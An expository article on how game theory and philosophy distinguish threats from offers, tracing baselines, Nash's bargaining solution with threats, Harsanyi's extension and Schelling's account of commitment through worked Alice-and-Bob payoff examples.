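# Telling threats from offers in bargaining and game theory

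## Why a threat and an offer can look the same in a payoff table

A threat and an offer are both conditional proposals. One party tells another what will happen if she does as he asks and what will happen if she doesn't. A robber says "your money or your life", and a shopkeeper says that a loaf costs three dollars. Each gives a person the choice of paying or going without something, and each hopes she will pay. Almost everyone can tell the robber from the shopkeeper, but game theorists, economists and philosophers have been trying since the 1950s to define the difference in general terms, and they still disagree.

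The difference between a threat and an offer matters both morally and strategically. Kiener's *Coercion*, an encyclopedia article on the philosophy of the subject, points out that coercion invalidates a patient's consent to a medical procedure and usually lessens the blame for what a person does under it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, observes that someone who gives in to a threat gives others a reason to threaten her, while someone who strikes a bargain gives them a reason to trade with her. A person who wanted to refuse every threat and take every good offer would therefore need a way to tell them apart.

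In Kiener's short version, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline for "worse" and "better."

### The vocabulary

Game theory describes a situation by its players, who make choices, and their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Here, the proposer is the player who makes a threat or an offer, and the target is the player who has to respond. It helps to assume transferable utility, meaning that the players value everything in a common unit, such as money, and can pay one another in it. A payment of 20 then lowers the payer's payoff by 20 and raises the recipient's by 20.

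The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players receive if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any one player can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. The disagreement point is easy to confuse with the baseline, which is the outcome for the target against which people judge whether a proposal harms or benefits her. In a shop the two are the same, because a customer who turns down a loaf leaves as she came. In a robbery they differ, because the disagreement point is the outcome in which the victim is shot, and nobody would measure her gains from that.

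Threats and offers can be defined relative to a baseline. A threat is a conditional commitment that leaves the target below the baseline if she refuses. An offer leaves her at the baseline if she refuses, and above it if she accepts on terms she likes. A promise is the proposer's commitment to do something the target wants if she complies. Offers usually contain a promise, and so do threats, though less obviously. As van Rooij and Franke (2012) note in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions*, a robber who would punish his victim either way gives her no reason to hand over her wallet.

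Warnings differ from both threats and offers. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) suggested using the word "warning" only when a speaker merely points out what he would have reason to do anyway. A landowner gives a warning if he tells a trespasser that he will call the police, but makes a threat if he says he will shoot. A warning also need not concern the speaker's own actions. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* gives the example of someone who shouts to a friend that the rope bridge will break if he steps onto it. The shout changes what the friend believes about the bridge without changing the bridge itself.

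### Alice, Bob and a difference of fifty

Suppose that Bob can do one of three things. He can Rest, which means minding his own business; he can Help Alice; or he can Harm her. Alice can do nothing except pay Bob money. Before any payment, their payoffs are these:

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 10 |
| Help | 30 | 4 |
| Harm | −50 | 8 |

Bob Rests if left to himself. Helping costs him 6 and harming costs him 2, so he will want something in return for either. He might make an offer: "Pay 20 and I will Help, otherwise I Rest." Or he might make a threat: "Pay 40 and I will Rest, otherwise I Harm."

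| Proposal | Alice if she pays | Alice if she refuses | Bob if she pays | Bob if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 10 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Threat | −40 | −50 | 50 | 8 |

In both rows, Alice gets 10 more by paying than by refusing. Each of her payoffs under the threat is 50 lower than the matching payoff under the offer.

A constant of this kind doesn't change what she should do. If one option beats another by 10, it still beats it by 10 after both drop by 50. The same is true of any gamble between them, because its average payoff also drops by 50. This is part of the standard theory of rational choice. Kıbrıs explains that a player's preferences determine her payoff function only up to a change of the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Transferable utility fixes *a*, since a dollar has to count the same for both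 players, but *b* can still take any value. So an observer who sees Alice pay, or who sees her two payoffs without knowing where the zero lies, can't tell which proposal she faced.

Alice can tell the threat from the offer. Moving the zero of a scale shifts every outcome by the same amount, but Bob's threat lowered only her two options, each by 50. It didn't change the value of a third outcome, in which he Rests and she keeps her money. She can still get that outcome under the offer by refusing, but she can't get it under the threat, so it isn't among her options there. Yet she needs to compare her options with that outcome to say that Bob has wronged her, or even that he has made her worse off.

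Bob gains 14 from the sale and 42 from a successful threat, but this difference depends on the numbers chosen and doesn't reliably distinguish a threat from an offer. If Harm leaves Alice at −22 instead of −50, and Bob demands 12 for leaving her alone, Alice gets −12 if she pays and −22 if she refuses, while Bob gets 22 if she pays and 8 if she refuses. Compared with the offer, both of Alice's payoffs are lower by 22 and both of Bob's are lower by 2, so each of them gains exactly as much from agreement as they did in the sale.

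Bargaining theory in the tradition of John Nash, whose 1950 solution divides up the players' gains over the disagreement point, cannot distinguish a threat from an offer. Kıbrıs calls the general principle welfarism, meaning that two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and disagreement point have the same solution, however different they are physically. Critics of cooperative game theory have long objected to this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar point with an example. Two people own $10,000 each, and one of them has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If he pays, she ends with $11,000 and he with $9,000. If she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Compared with the outcome where she presses the button, the payment leaves both better off, so it looks like a trade.

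### Putting the missing outcome back

Philosophers defining the two words have added the third outcome themselves. *Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) describes a test by Hillel Steiner that compares three payoffs for the target: *a* if she complies, *b* if she refuses, and *n* if no proposal had been made. An offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*. For Alice *n* is 0, so Bob's offer gives 10 > 0 = 0 and his threat gives 0 > −40 > −50, and the test classifies both correctly. Steiner called a mixture of the two, where *a* > *n* > *b*, a "throffer". "Pay 20 and I will Help, otherwise I Harm" is an example, with 10 > 0 > −50.

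Stevens objected that bad offers are still offers. Someone who proposes a handful of beans for a cow has made an offer, even if the owner would rather keep her cow. Similarly, if Bob asked 35 for Help, Alice would end up at −5 by accepting, so Steiner's test would not count his proposal as an offer. The fix is to compare each of Alice's options with what it would have been worth if Bob had said nothing. If she had handed him 20 unprompted, he would have Rested and she would have been at −20. The offer raises that to 10 and leaves refusing at 0. If she had handed him 40 unprompted, she would have been at −40. The threat leaves that unchanged but lowers refusing from 0 to −50. On this account, an offer raises the value of complying, while a threat lowers the value of refusing. Bob's poor proposal therefore counts as an offer, because it raises the value of paying 35 from −35 to −5.

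This is an improvement, and it shows something about how the two proposals work that the inequalities alone do not. It also requires more information than Steiner's test did, all of it about what would have happened if Bob had made no proposal.

### Bob has to bind himself either way

Bob's own incentives might distinguish a threat from an offer without any appeal to such a world. Schelling thought a threat was distinctive because the proposer asserts that he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arises. Bob's threat fits this description because, once Alice has refused, carrying it out gives him 8, while Resting would give him 10. Unless something commits him to carrying it out, she has reason to think he won't.

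But the offer has the same weakness. Once Alice has paid her 20, Helping leaves Bob with 24 and Resting leaves him with 30, so he would prefer to keep the money and rest. He needs credibility in both cases, meaning that Alice must have reason to believe he will do what he said. Suppose she thinks he will keep his word with probability *q*. Buying Help then brings her 30*q* − 20 on average, which beats 0 only if *q* is above two thirds. If she refuses the threat, she loses 50*q* on average, so paying 40 to avoid it makes sense only if *q* is above four fifths. (The difference of 50 between the two proposals holds only while she believes Bob completely.) Shopkeepers avoid the problem by handing over the bread as they take the money, and courts and reputations give them further reason to keep their word. Robbers can have more trouble making their promises credible than their threats. Schelling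 describes a holdup man whose rich victim has no cash on him. The robber must take a hostage while he waits for payment, and then find a way to commit himself to giving the hostage back without getting caught.

The timing of Bob's temptation to break his word does not always distinguish a threat from an offer. With the payoffs described, the temptation comes after a refusal if he has made a threat and after a payment if he has made an offer. But if Harm brings him 12 instead of 8, because he enjoys it, the timing changes while Alice's payoffs from "pay 40 and I will Rest, otherwise I Harm" are still −40 and −50. Bob no longer needs to bind himself to punish a refusal, so that half of the proposal is now what Schelling calls a warning. Like the shopkeeper, he must instead bind himself to keep his word after he is paid, because Resting would then give him 50 and Harming her would give him 52.

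Steiner's test gives the same result. Bob would now choose harm if nobody bargained, so *n* falls to −50, and −40 > −50 = −50 is the pattern of an offer. Stevens's version also classifies the proposal as an offer, but few people would accept that a robber is making an offer just because he enjoys doing harm.

### What should fix the baseline?

The sadistic Bob is an extreme case, but ordinary disputes also depend on what counts as the "default". *Extortion and trade negotiations*, which describes extortion as a sequence of moves, requires, among other conditions, that the victim end up worse off than the default both by giving in and by resisting a threat that is then carried out. Bob's original threat easily meets the conditions. In practice, though, each side has its own default. When management wants to cut pay, the union can say that the default is decent pay, which has long been company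 policy, and management can answer that it is a profitable company in a shrinking industry. Similarly, if one person has water, another has food, and both will die unless they trade, death is their disagreement point. It is much less clear that death should be the baseline, since neither would ever let that happen.

Even Bob's honest offer can become a threat. He profits from any price for Help above 6, and Alice from any price below 30. Suppose he announces that he will take 29 or nothing. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* calls this brinkmanship, a threat to blow up the deal, and distinguishes it from extortion by its different default point. If the baseline is no sale, refusing leaves Alice no worse off, and Bob is only driving a hard bargain. If they have always traded at 18, she expected to gain 12. Under his ultimatum she gains 1 if she accepts and nothing if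 she refuses, so either way she is worse off than she expected.

One way to choose between such baselines is by prediction. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions, as a possible definition of the default, what a player would have done if he were simply maximizing his own utility, but admits that the notion remains vague. This definition requires no moral judgment, and it gives the right answer for the Bob who would rather Rest. For the Bob who enjoys harming Alice, it sets her baseline at −50, which makes his demand an offer. The alternative is to ask what Bob owes Alice. If he owes it to her to leave her alone, her baseline is 0 whatever he enjoys, and his demand is a threat again. But then we have to know what he owes her before we can say whether he has threatened her, so a formal definition meant to help settle moral questions already assumes the answer to one. Robert Nozick distinguished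 the normally expected course of events from the morally required one in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed since then about which to use. The mathematical theories face the same question of what should fix the baseline, and whether anything can fix it without a moral judgment.

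## Nash's bargaining theory and the price of a threat, 1950 to 2025

In his first paper on bargaining, *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash avoided the problem of the baseline by leaving harm out. He considered two people who can gain by working together in more than one way, and assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without consent. Bob's Harm breaks that assumption, so the theory covers his sale but not his robbery. Three years later Nash dropped the assumption and let each player choose what to do if the talks failed. The players competed to set the disagreement point, and Nash could calculate what a threat was worth.

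### Dividing a gain when nobody can do harm

Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining to an undergraduate course in international economics, possibly the only formal economics course he took. At the time, economists thought that the division of a bargain depended on the parties' skill and that theory could not predict it. Nash assumed that both parties were equally skilled and knew each other's tastes, and looked for a unique solution.

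His method was to list properties that a reasonable division should have, and then to show that only one division has them all. He drew every possible outcome as a point on a graph, with one player's payoff on each axis, and put the zero of both scales at the outcome in which the two do not cooperate. The players can always toss a coin between two outcomes, so every point on the line between two possible points is possible as well. Nash's conditions come to this:

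- Changing the units of either player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- No other possible outcome is better for both players.
- If the graph is symmetrical between the players, they get equal payoffs.
- If the players would agree on some outcome when many are possible, they would still agree on it after some of the others became impossible.

Only the point with the largest product of the two players' gains meets all four. To prove this, Nash took that point and rescaled both payoffs so that it lay at (1, 1). No possible point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the possible points therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the players and has one side along the line where payoffs add up to 2. If everything in the square were possible, the second and third conditions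 would pick out (1, 1). Since (1, 1) was also possible to begin with, the fourth condition makes it the solution of the original problem too. With the disagreement payoffs *d* written out, the players choose the payoffs *u* that maximize

(*u*_Alice − *d*_Alice) × (*u*_Bob − *d*_Bob).

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money, so they barter. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Bill did better.

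The problem is simpler when the bargainers can pay each other money. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each bargainer gains the same amount. Alice and Bob have 10 between them if Bob Rests and 34 if he Helps, so agreement gains them 24, or 12 each. Alice therefore pays Bob 18 for Help, which leaves her with 12 and him with 22.

Without the assumption about consent, the same formula would also cover the milder robbery described earlier, in which Harm leaves Alice at −22. If Bob can't Help, agreement is worth 24, as in the sale, so the two cases have the same graph and the four conditions apply identically to both. Nash excluded the robbery from his 1950 theory by stating the consent assumption in ordinary English before he introduced the mathematics.

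### Letting the players set the disagreement point

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarize his game, which has two stages. In the first, each player independently commits to a threat, which can be any action available to them or a random mixture of actions. The two threats together determine the disagreement payoffs, from which the players bargain in the second stage. Nash had them state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for, and if not, both must carry out their threats.

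A threat here is a policy that one player will follow if the other does not comply. Nash thought it essential that something compel the player to follow it, because "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". Bob, for example, would rather Rest once Alice has refused. The game therefore needs someone to enforce commitments as well as contracts, whom the economist Eric van Damme calls an umpire in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi, later proposed ruling out any plan that a player would abandon when it was time to act. Without the umpire, Bob's threat fails Selten's test, and Alice can ignore it.

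A threat need not be harmful under this definition. If Bob commits to Rest, Rest is his threat. Houba and Bolt, in a survey of bargaining models, use the word just as broadly, for everything negotiators can do outside the negotiating room. Their examples are strikes and trade wars, but a shopkeeper keeping his bread on the shelf would also count.

The demand stage has many equilibria. Suppose that Bob has committed to Rest, so that there is 24 to gain. If Bob demands a gain of 20 and Alice demands 4, neither can do better by changing only their own demand. The same is true of every other pair of demands that adds up to 24. Nash chose between them by adding a little uncertainty about whether two demands are compatible. Let *h*(*x* + *y*) be the probability that Bob's demand for a gain of *x* and Alice's demand for a gain of *y* can both be met. It is 1 up to a total of 24 and then falls quickly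 towards 0. Bob's expected gain is *x* times *h*, which is greatest when *h* + *xh′* = 0, where *h′* is the slope of *h*. Alice's is greatest when *h* + *yh′* = 0. Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*. As the uncertainty shrinks, the two demands approach 12 each, the same division that the conditions of 1950 produce.

Nash wanted the two methods to support each other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, had already announced one derivation from axioms and another from a model of the negotiation. To cover threats, he added two axioms. One amounts to assuming that each player has a best threat, and the other is that a player can't improve his payoff by giving up some of his options. A button that only hurts someone else can therefore never be a disadvantage to its owner, and Bob's case shows how large an advantage it can be.

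### What Harm is worth to Bob

With transferable utility, Nash's theory reduces to one short formula. Let *M* be the largest joint payoff that the players can reach, which here is the 34 they have when Bob Helps. Agreement adds *M* − *d*_Alice − *d*_Bob to what they would have without it, and each player gets half of that. Bob ends with

*d*_Bob + (*M* − *d*_Alice − *d*_Bob)/2 = (*M* + *d*_Bob − *d*_Alice)/2,

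and Alice ends with (*M* + *d*_Alice − *d*_Bob)/2. The threats don't affect *M*. When Bob chooses his, he therefore cares only about the difference *d*_Bob − *d*_Alice, which he wants to make as large as possible and she wants to make as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and John von Neumann had proved that every such game has a definite value that each side can secure. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this short form of Nash's solution to Lloyd Shapley. Kalai and Kalai found it independently and called it the CoCo value.

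Alice can only pay, and a commitment to pay Bob after a breakdown would help him, so her best threat is to pay nothing. That leaves Bob's choice of a fallback:

| Bob's fallback | *d*_Alice | *d*_Bob | Difference | Bob ends with | Alice ends with | Alice pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 30 | 4 | −26 | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Rest | 0 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 18 |
| Harm | −50 | 8 | 58 | 46 | −12 | 42 |

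Bob does best when his fallback is Harm. He never carries it out, because Alice agrees to his terms. He Helps her in every row, and his fallback changes only the price. When the fallback is Harm, she ends up 12 worse off than if she had never met him, even though his help is worth 30 to her.

Alice pays 42, of which 18 is for Help and 24 is for not being harmed. Both amounts follow from the same rule. When Bob changes his fallback, his final payoff rises by half of what the change takes from Alice's fallback payoff plus half of what it adds to his own. Going from Help to Rest takes 30 from hers and adds 6 to his, so he gains 18. Going from Rest to Harm takes 50 from hers and 2 from his, so he gains 24. Most people would regard the first step as selling and the second as robbery. The formula, however, uses only the differences between fallbacks and doesn't treat Rest as a baseline, so someone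 who saw the table's numbers without the row names could not tell where leaving Alice alone ends and harming her begins.

The need for an umpire doesn't separate threats from offers either, because Bob may need one to withhold a kindness as well as to do harm. The original Bob needs an umpire to make Harm believable, but not Rest. A kinder Bob might enjoy Helping, so that it brings him 12 instead of 4. Without bargaining he would Help for nothing, so he needs an umpire to make Rest believable. If he can bind himself to Rest unless Alice pays, the formula gives him (42 + 10 − 0)/2 = 26, and she pays 14 for help that she would otherwise have had for free.

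Bob profits from committing to harm Alice as long as he would lose less than she would if he carried it out, so he would still gain a little even if he stood to lose 49. In the earlier example of the two people with $10,000 each, the owner of the button demanded $1,000, but she could have demanded more. By Nash's formula she could expect to end up with (20,000 + 9,500 − 0)/2 = $14,750, which includes a payment of $4,750.

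Alice would do better if she could retaliate, for example by reducing Bob's payoff by 40 at a loss of 5 to herself. If both commit to their most damaging threats, Bob's fallback payoff is −32 and hers is −55, so the difference shrinks from 58 to 23. Bob then ends with 28.5 and Alice with 5.5. Her power to retaliate raises her payoff by 17.5, which is half of 40 − 5. Nash's theory can thus be used to calculate what a deterrent is worth to a target, but it values her power to harm Bob the same way whether she is defending herself or starting the fight.

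### Harsanyi's extension to many players

With three or more players, groups can threaten other groups. In 1953, Shapley proposed a way to value each player's position in such games, starting from the total that each coalition could guarantee its own members. According to Kohlberg and Neyman, Shapley himself saw that this approach failed to distinguish a threat that hurts only its target from one that also hurts the person who makes it.

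Their example has two players. If the first chooses "up", the players get either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, depending on the second player's move. If the first chooses "down", both get nothing. Shapley's method gives them 3.5 and 2.5, and Nash's gives them 3 each. Now suppose the first player loses 1 by choosing "down" when the second makes one of her two moves. Each player can still guarantee the same amount as before, so Shapley's figures don't change, but the first player's share under Nash's method falls to 2.5.

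In 1963 Harsanyi extended Nash's treatment to any number of players. For each coalition, he asked how large a lead it could guarantee over everyone else if each side acted as one player and tried to maximize its own total minus the other's. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of Threats*, studied the resulting functions, in which a coalition's lead is always the negative of its opponents' lead. Their formula for the value of a player's position averages the leads of all coalitions of each size that include the player, then averages those results across all sizes from one to the whole group. For two players this is Nash's formula. They also showed that the value follows from a short list of axioms, including one of "balanced threats". In games where the players can only shift payoffs among themselves, this axiom requires that everyone get zero if no coalition can secure a lead over the rest.

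Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, applied the formula to corruption. If a regulator approves a project, she and three other people get 1 each, and if she refuses, all four get nothing. Alone or with one ally, she can guarantee no more than a tie with the others. With two allies she can guarantee a lead of 2 over the fourth person, and all four together get 4, so her position is worth (0 + 0 + 2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. The others are left with five sixths each. As the number of people grows, the value of her position comes to about a quarter of total output. If the project needs the approval of two regulators, their positions are together worth 42 percent, but if either can approve it alone, the figure drops to 8.5 percent. An expected penalty for refusing without a valid reason also reduces the value of a regulator's position. If the penalty is a fraction *c* of the lost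 output, the value is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a penalty of half the lost output would cut it by three quarters.

These results are useful for designing rules against bribery, but we have to know from outside the formula that this is bribery. Suppose the regulator is replaced by an inventor whose machine the others need. If she lends it, everyone gets 1, and if she keeps it, everyone gets nothing. Her position is worth the same quarter of output, which many people would call a fair license fee. Harsanyi's extension distinguishes threats that would hurt the person making them a little from those that would hurt them a lot, but it does not distinguish threats from offers. Nor does *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023), which extends the value to games whose state changes during play, using a weakened form of the axiom of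 balanced threats.

### Harming while waiting for an answer

Nash's umpire is hard to find in practice, since courts enforce contracts but don't usually enforce a promise to hurt someone. Abreu and Pearce replaced the umpire with reputation. In their model, two people play the same game repeatedly, collecting payoffs each round, until one accepts the other's terms and they sign an enforceable contract. If both are certain to be rational, almost any efficient division can result. Abreu and Pearce therefore added a small chance that each player is a stubborn type, who follows a fixed strategy regardless of the payoff. A rational player can pretend to be stubborn, and giving up the pretense amounts to accepting the other side's terms.

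Suppose Bob insists on 46 a day and Harms Alice every day until she agrees, while she insists on the 12 she would get in an honest sale. Alice loses 38 for each day she holds out instead of accepting his terms, since she gets −50 instead of −12. Bob loses only 14 for each day he holds out instead of accepting hers. Each would get 24 a day more if the other gave in than by giving in themselves. In equilibrium, each player gives in at a rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. With an interest rate of *r*, this rate is 38*r*/24 for Bob and 14*r*/24 for Alice.

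Because Bob is readier to give in, his reputation for stubbornness grows faster than Alice's. A rational Bob would probably have given in early, so if he hasn't, Alice soon suspects that he is truly stubborn. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, so Alice has to give in at the very start with a high probability, which approaches 1 as stubborn types become rare. Abreu and Pearce proved that if the possible stubborn types include one who demands Nash's share and plays Nash's threat while waiting, rational players end up with almost exactly the payoffs of Nash's 1953 theory. This holds even if other stubborn types change their demands over time or react to what the other player does.

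In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) reached Nash's solution again by developing a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue. They applied the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts, and observed that enforcing threats is "much less problematic" there than in Nash's original setting.

Both papers make threats credible without separating them from offers. In the 2007 model, an action matters only for the payoffs it gives each player during the wait, and the advice to a bargainer is to choose one that hurts the other side without hurting herself too much. A shopkeeper who keeps his shutters down until customers meet his price is following the same advice as Bob. The main difference from Nash's own game is that Harm can now happen on every day that Alice holds out.

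### Threats to leave

Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra use the word "threat" for something milder. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024), a coalition threatens a proposed agreement if its members could leave and all do better on their own. The definition doesn't consider what happens to the players they leave behind. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray 2025) develops the theory further. In both versions, the players still maximize a product of gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, but only among agreements that no coalition would leave. What a coalition could get by leaving therefore limits the possible agreements, but it is not subtracted from the payoffs when gains are calculated.

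The distinction affects the result. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can divide 60 if all three agree, and each get nothing if they don't. Nash's product gives them 20 each. Now suppose Bob and Carol could leave together and share 30. Under Ray and Vohra's rule nothing changes, because the two already get 40 by staying. If leaving would bring them 50, they get 25 each and Alice gets 10. Harsanyi's method would reward them for a much smaller advantage. If Bob and Carol can secure a lead of 30 over Alice, and no other pair can secure any lead, Bob's value is (0 + 15 + 60)/3 = 25 and Alice's is 10.

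Ray and Vohra derive this treatment from a new axiom. Suppose the players would choose one agreement over another, and no coalition would walk out on either. The axiom requires that there be at least one way to scale up everyone's payoffs in both agreements, without changing the threats, that leaves the players' choice the same. Ray and Vohra also cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who ran bargaining experiments in 1989 and argued that a threat to leave is credible only if the player would get more by leaving than by staying. An outside option worse than the likely agreement should therefore make no difference.

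This rule comes close to what a theory of threats needs when it is applied to Bob. Harm gives him only 8, so it is worthless as an option to leave. He can get 22 from an honest sale, and Alice could ignore the threat. But the rule treats honest alternatives the same way. An offer from another customer that would leave Bob with 16 would not raise his price to Alice either. The rule also applies only to what the modeler classes as an option to leave. If the modeler enters Harm as the disagreement point instead, Bob subtracts it as before and gets 46. In the 2025 paper, coalitions that separate do whatever is best for themselves given what the others do, so the original Bob would Rest after leaving, but a Bob who enjoys harming Alice would still Harm her. The test therefore checks whether a threat is credible, and it rules out a robber's threat only if he would not really want to carry it out.

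Vohra and Ray also question whether Nash's rule is as fair as many people think. The rule sets aside what each party could get alone and divides only what remains. They suggest moving as close to equal total payoffs as possible instead, stopping only where some coalition would leave. This weakens the case that parties are entitled to keep their fallbacks, which seems right when the fallback is Harm. But a fallback can also be a person's savings or skills, and equalizing totals would discount those too.

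In the usual theory of coalitions, a group can reject an agreement only because of what its own members would get. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, allow groups to impose vetoes or threats on what other players receive, and ask whether any stable agreement survives. Ordinary games can lack an agreement that no group would reject, but they always have one if players may divide their time among several coalitions. With threats against outsiders, even this weaker kind of stability can fail, although it is guaranteed under certain conditions of convexity and symmetry. The model describes a veto by the payoffs it blocks, so it would treat a landlord who uses a veto to extort money from his neighbors the same as a neighbor who uses one to keep a factory out of her garden, if both vetoes blocked the same payoffs.

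## Schelling on commitment, and the formal definitions that followed, 1956 to 2012

Nash assumed an umpire who would enforce Bob's threats, but people threaten one another every day without one. To explain how, Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain power over someone else by giving up some of his own choices, an idea he developed in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Other writers later turned this idea into formal definitions of threats and promises, which separate real commitments from empty ones quite well but have more trouble separating threats from offers.

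### Gaining power by giving up choices

In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000. If he just says that this is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and stands to lose $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit really is $16,000, and the seller can take it or leave it. (The seller could also pay the third person a little to cancel the bet, so contracts like this bind people less firmly than they seem to.)

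Bargainers can also limit their own choices in other ways. A union leader can stir up the members until they would throw him out for accepting a low wage. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change, and a driver can go too fast to stop. Each leaves the other side with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a result that nobody wants.

The buyer commits to an action whatever the seller does, whereas someone making a threat commits to a response that depends on what the other person does. Bob has to bind himself to Harm Alice if she refuses and to Rest if she pays, because she has no reason to pay him if he will do the same thing either way. Cooperation can require conditional commitments too. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a model from 2009 in which players bind themselves unconditionally before they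 play. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, no single player's unconditional commitment leads to cooperation. A model from 2010 therefore includes conditional commitments, and also lets players decline to commit at all.

If anyone can make a binding commitment, whoever commits first takes nearly everything. Schelling pointed out that a player in Nash's theory threatens in order to get some agreement, and the two players then bargain over which one. A player who can commit himself to particular terms doesn't have to bargain. Suppose Bob commits first to "Pay 79 and I will Help, otherwise I Harm." Alice gets −49 by paying and −50 by refusing, so she pays, and Bob gets 83, compared with 46 under Nash's formula. If Alice instead commits first to pay 7 for Help and nothing for anything else, Bob gets 11 by Helping and at most 10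 otherwise, so he Helps and she gets 23.

Schelling also rejected a claim he found in Luce and Raiffa's book on game theory, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the person making it. Nash's formula has a similar feature, but in Schelling's theory Bob could demand 49 for leaving Alice alone even if harming her would cost him 60, as long as she believed he had committed himself to carrying out the threat. Schelling imagined someone threatening to blow his own brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. You will hand over the toast if you know he has arranged things so that he must otherwise do it.

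The target's best defense against a threat is to act or commit herself before it arrives. She can also make herself hard to reach, since a kidnapper who can't contact the family can't collect a ransom. A third person can sometimes protect her. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one player nullifies a second player's threat against a third by making "a threat to the threat". This works if the protector commits first but fails if he commits last.

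### Promises and warnings

In Schelling's analysis, a threat can consist of two acts. Bob first changes his own incentives, for example by staking his reputation on punishing a refusal, and then tells Alice what he now has reason to do. The second act is in effect a warning, because it is a true statement about what he would do anyway. If Bob is properly committed, his words are as honest as those of the landowner who says he will call the police. They are still part of a threat because he gave himself the incentive in order to influence Alice.

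Promises are commitments too, and can be just as hard to make. The law gives companies a right to be sued, which helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, and the victim may be desperate to promise not to identify him, but they may find no way to make the promise binding.

Schelling considered defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. Van Rooij and Franke cite a related observation by the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken that a threat creates no obligation. If Jones threatens to punish Smith for giggling, and Smith giggles, Smith has no right to be punished and won't insist on it.

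This comes close to ordinary usage, but Schelling found cases that complicate it. In one of his games, the target gets 5 if nobody makes any commitments. The proposer wants her to choose differently and threatens to cut her payoff to 1 if she doesn't. The threat is useless on its own, because if she made the choice he wants, his best reply would leave her with 0. So he also promises a reply that leaves her with 4. Once he has made the threat, she is glad of the promise. But the threat wouldn't work without the promise, so the promise leaves her with 4 instead of 5, and she would release him from it in advance if she could.

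Schelling concluded that "threat" and "promise" are probably best treated as names for "different aspects of the same tactic of selective and conditional self-commitment". He thought we can use the target's interest to distinguish them only in certain simple cases.

Schelling did have a narrower idea of extortion. He called a threat extortionate when the threatened act lies outside the matter under negotiation, and he recommended keeping such threats off the agenda. For example, two countries might be negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars when one threatens to raise an unrelated tariff purely as a punishment. Bob's Harm fits the description, since it has nothing to do with the help he could sell. But the test depends on who sets the agenda, because once Bob has put Harm on it, Harm is part of the negotiation.

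### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling divided threats into deterrence, meant to stop someone from doing something, and compellence, meant to make someone do something. He adopted the word "compellence" for want of a better one.

Threats meant to deter and threats meant to compel differ in who has to move first. If my car is blocking your way, I can sit still, and you decide whether to drive into me. To make me move by threatening a collision, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent it. An army that wants to deter an advance can lay a minefield and wait. To force a retreat, it has to start something, such as a grass fire upwind of the enemy.

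Someone making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, and ideally never has to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying, but the deadline must leave her enough time to comply. She also has to know how much will satisfy the other side. The demand "go back," unlike "stop where you are," leaves unclear how far she must go.

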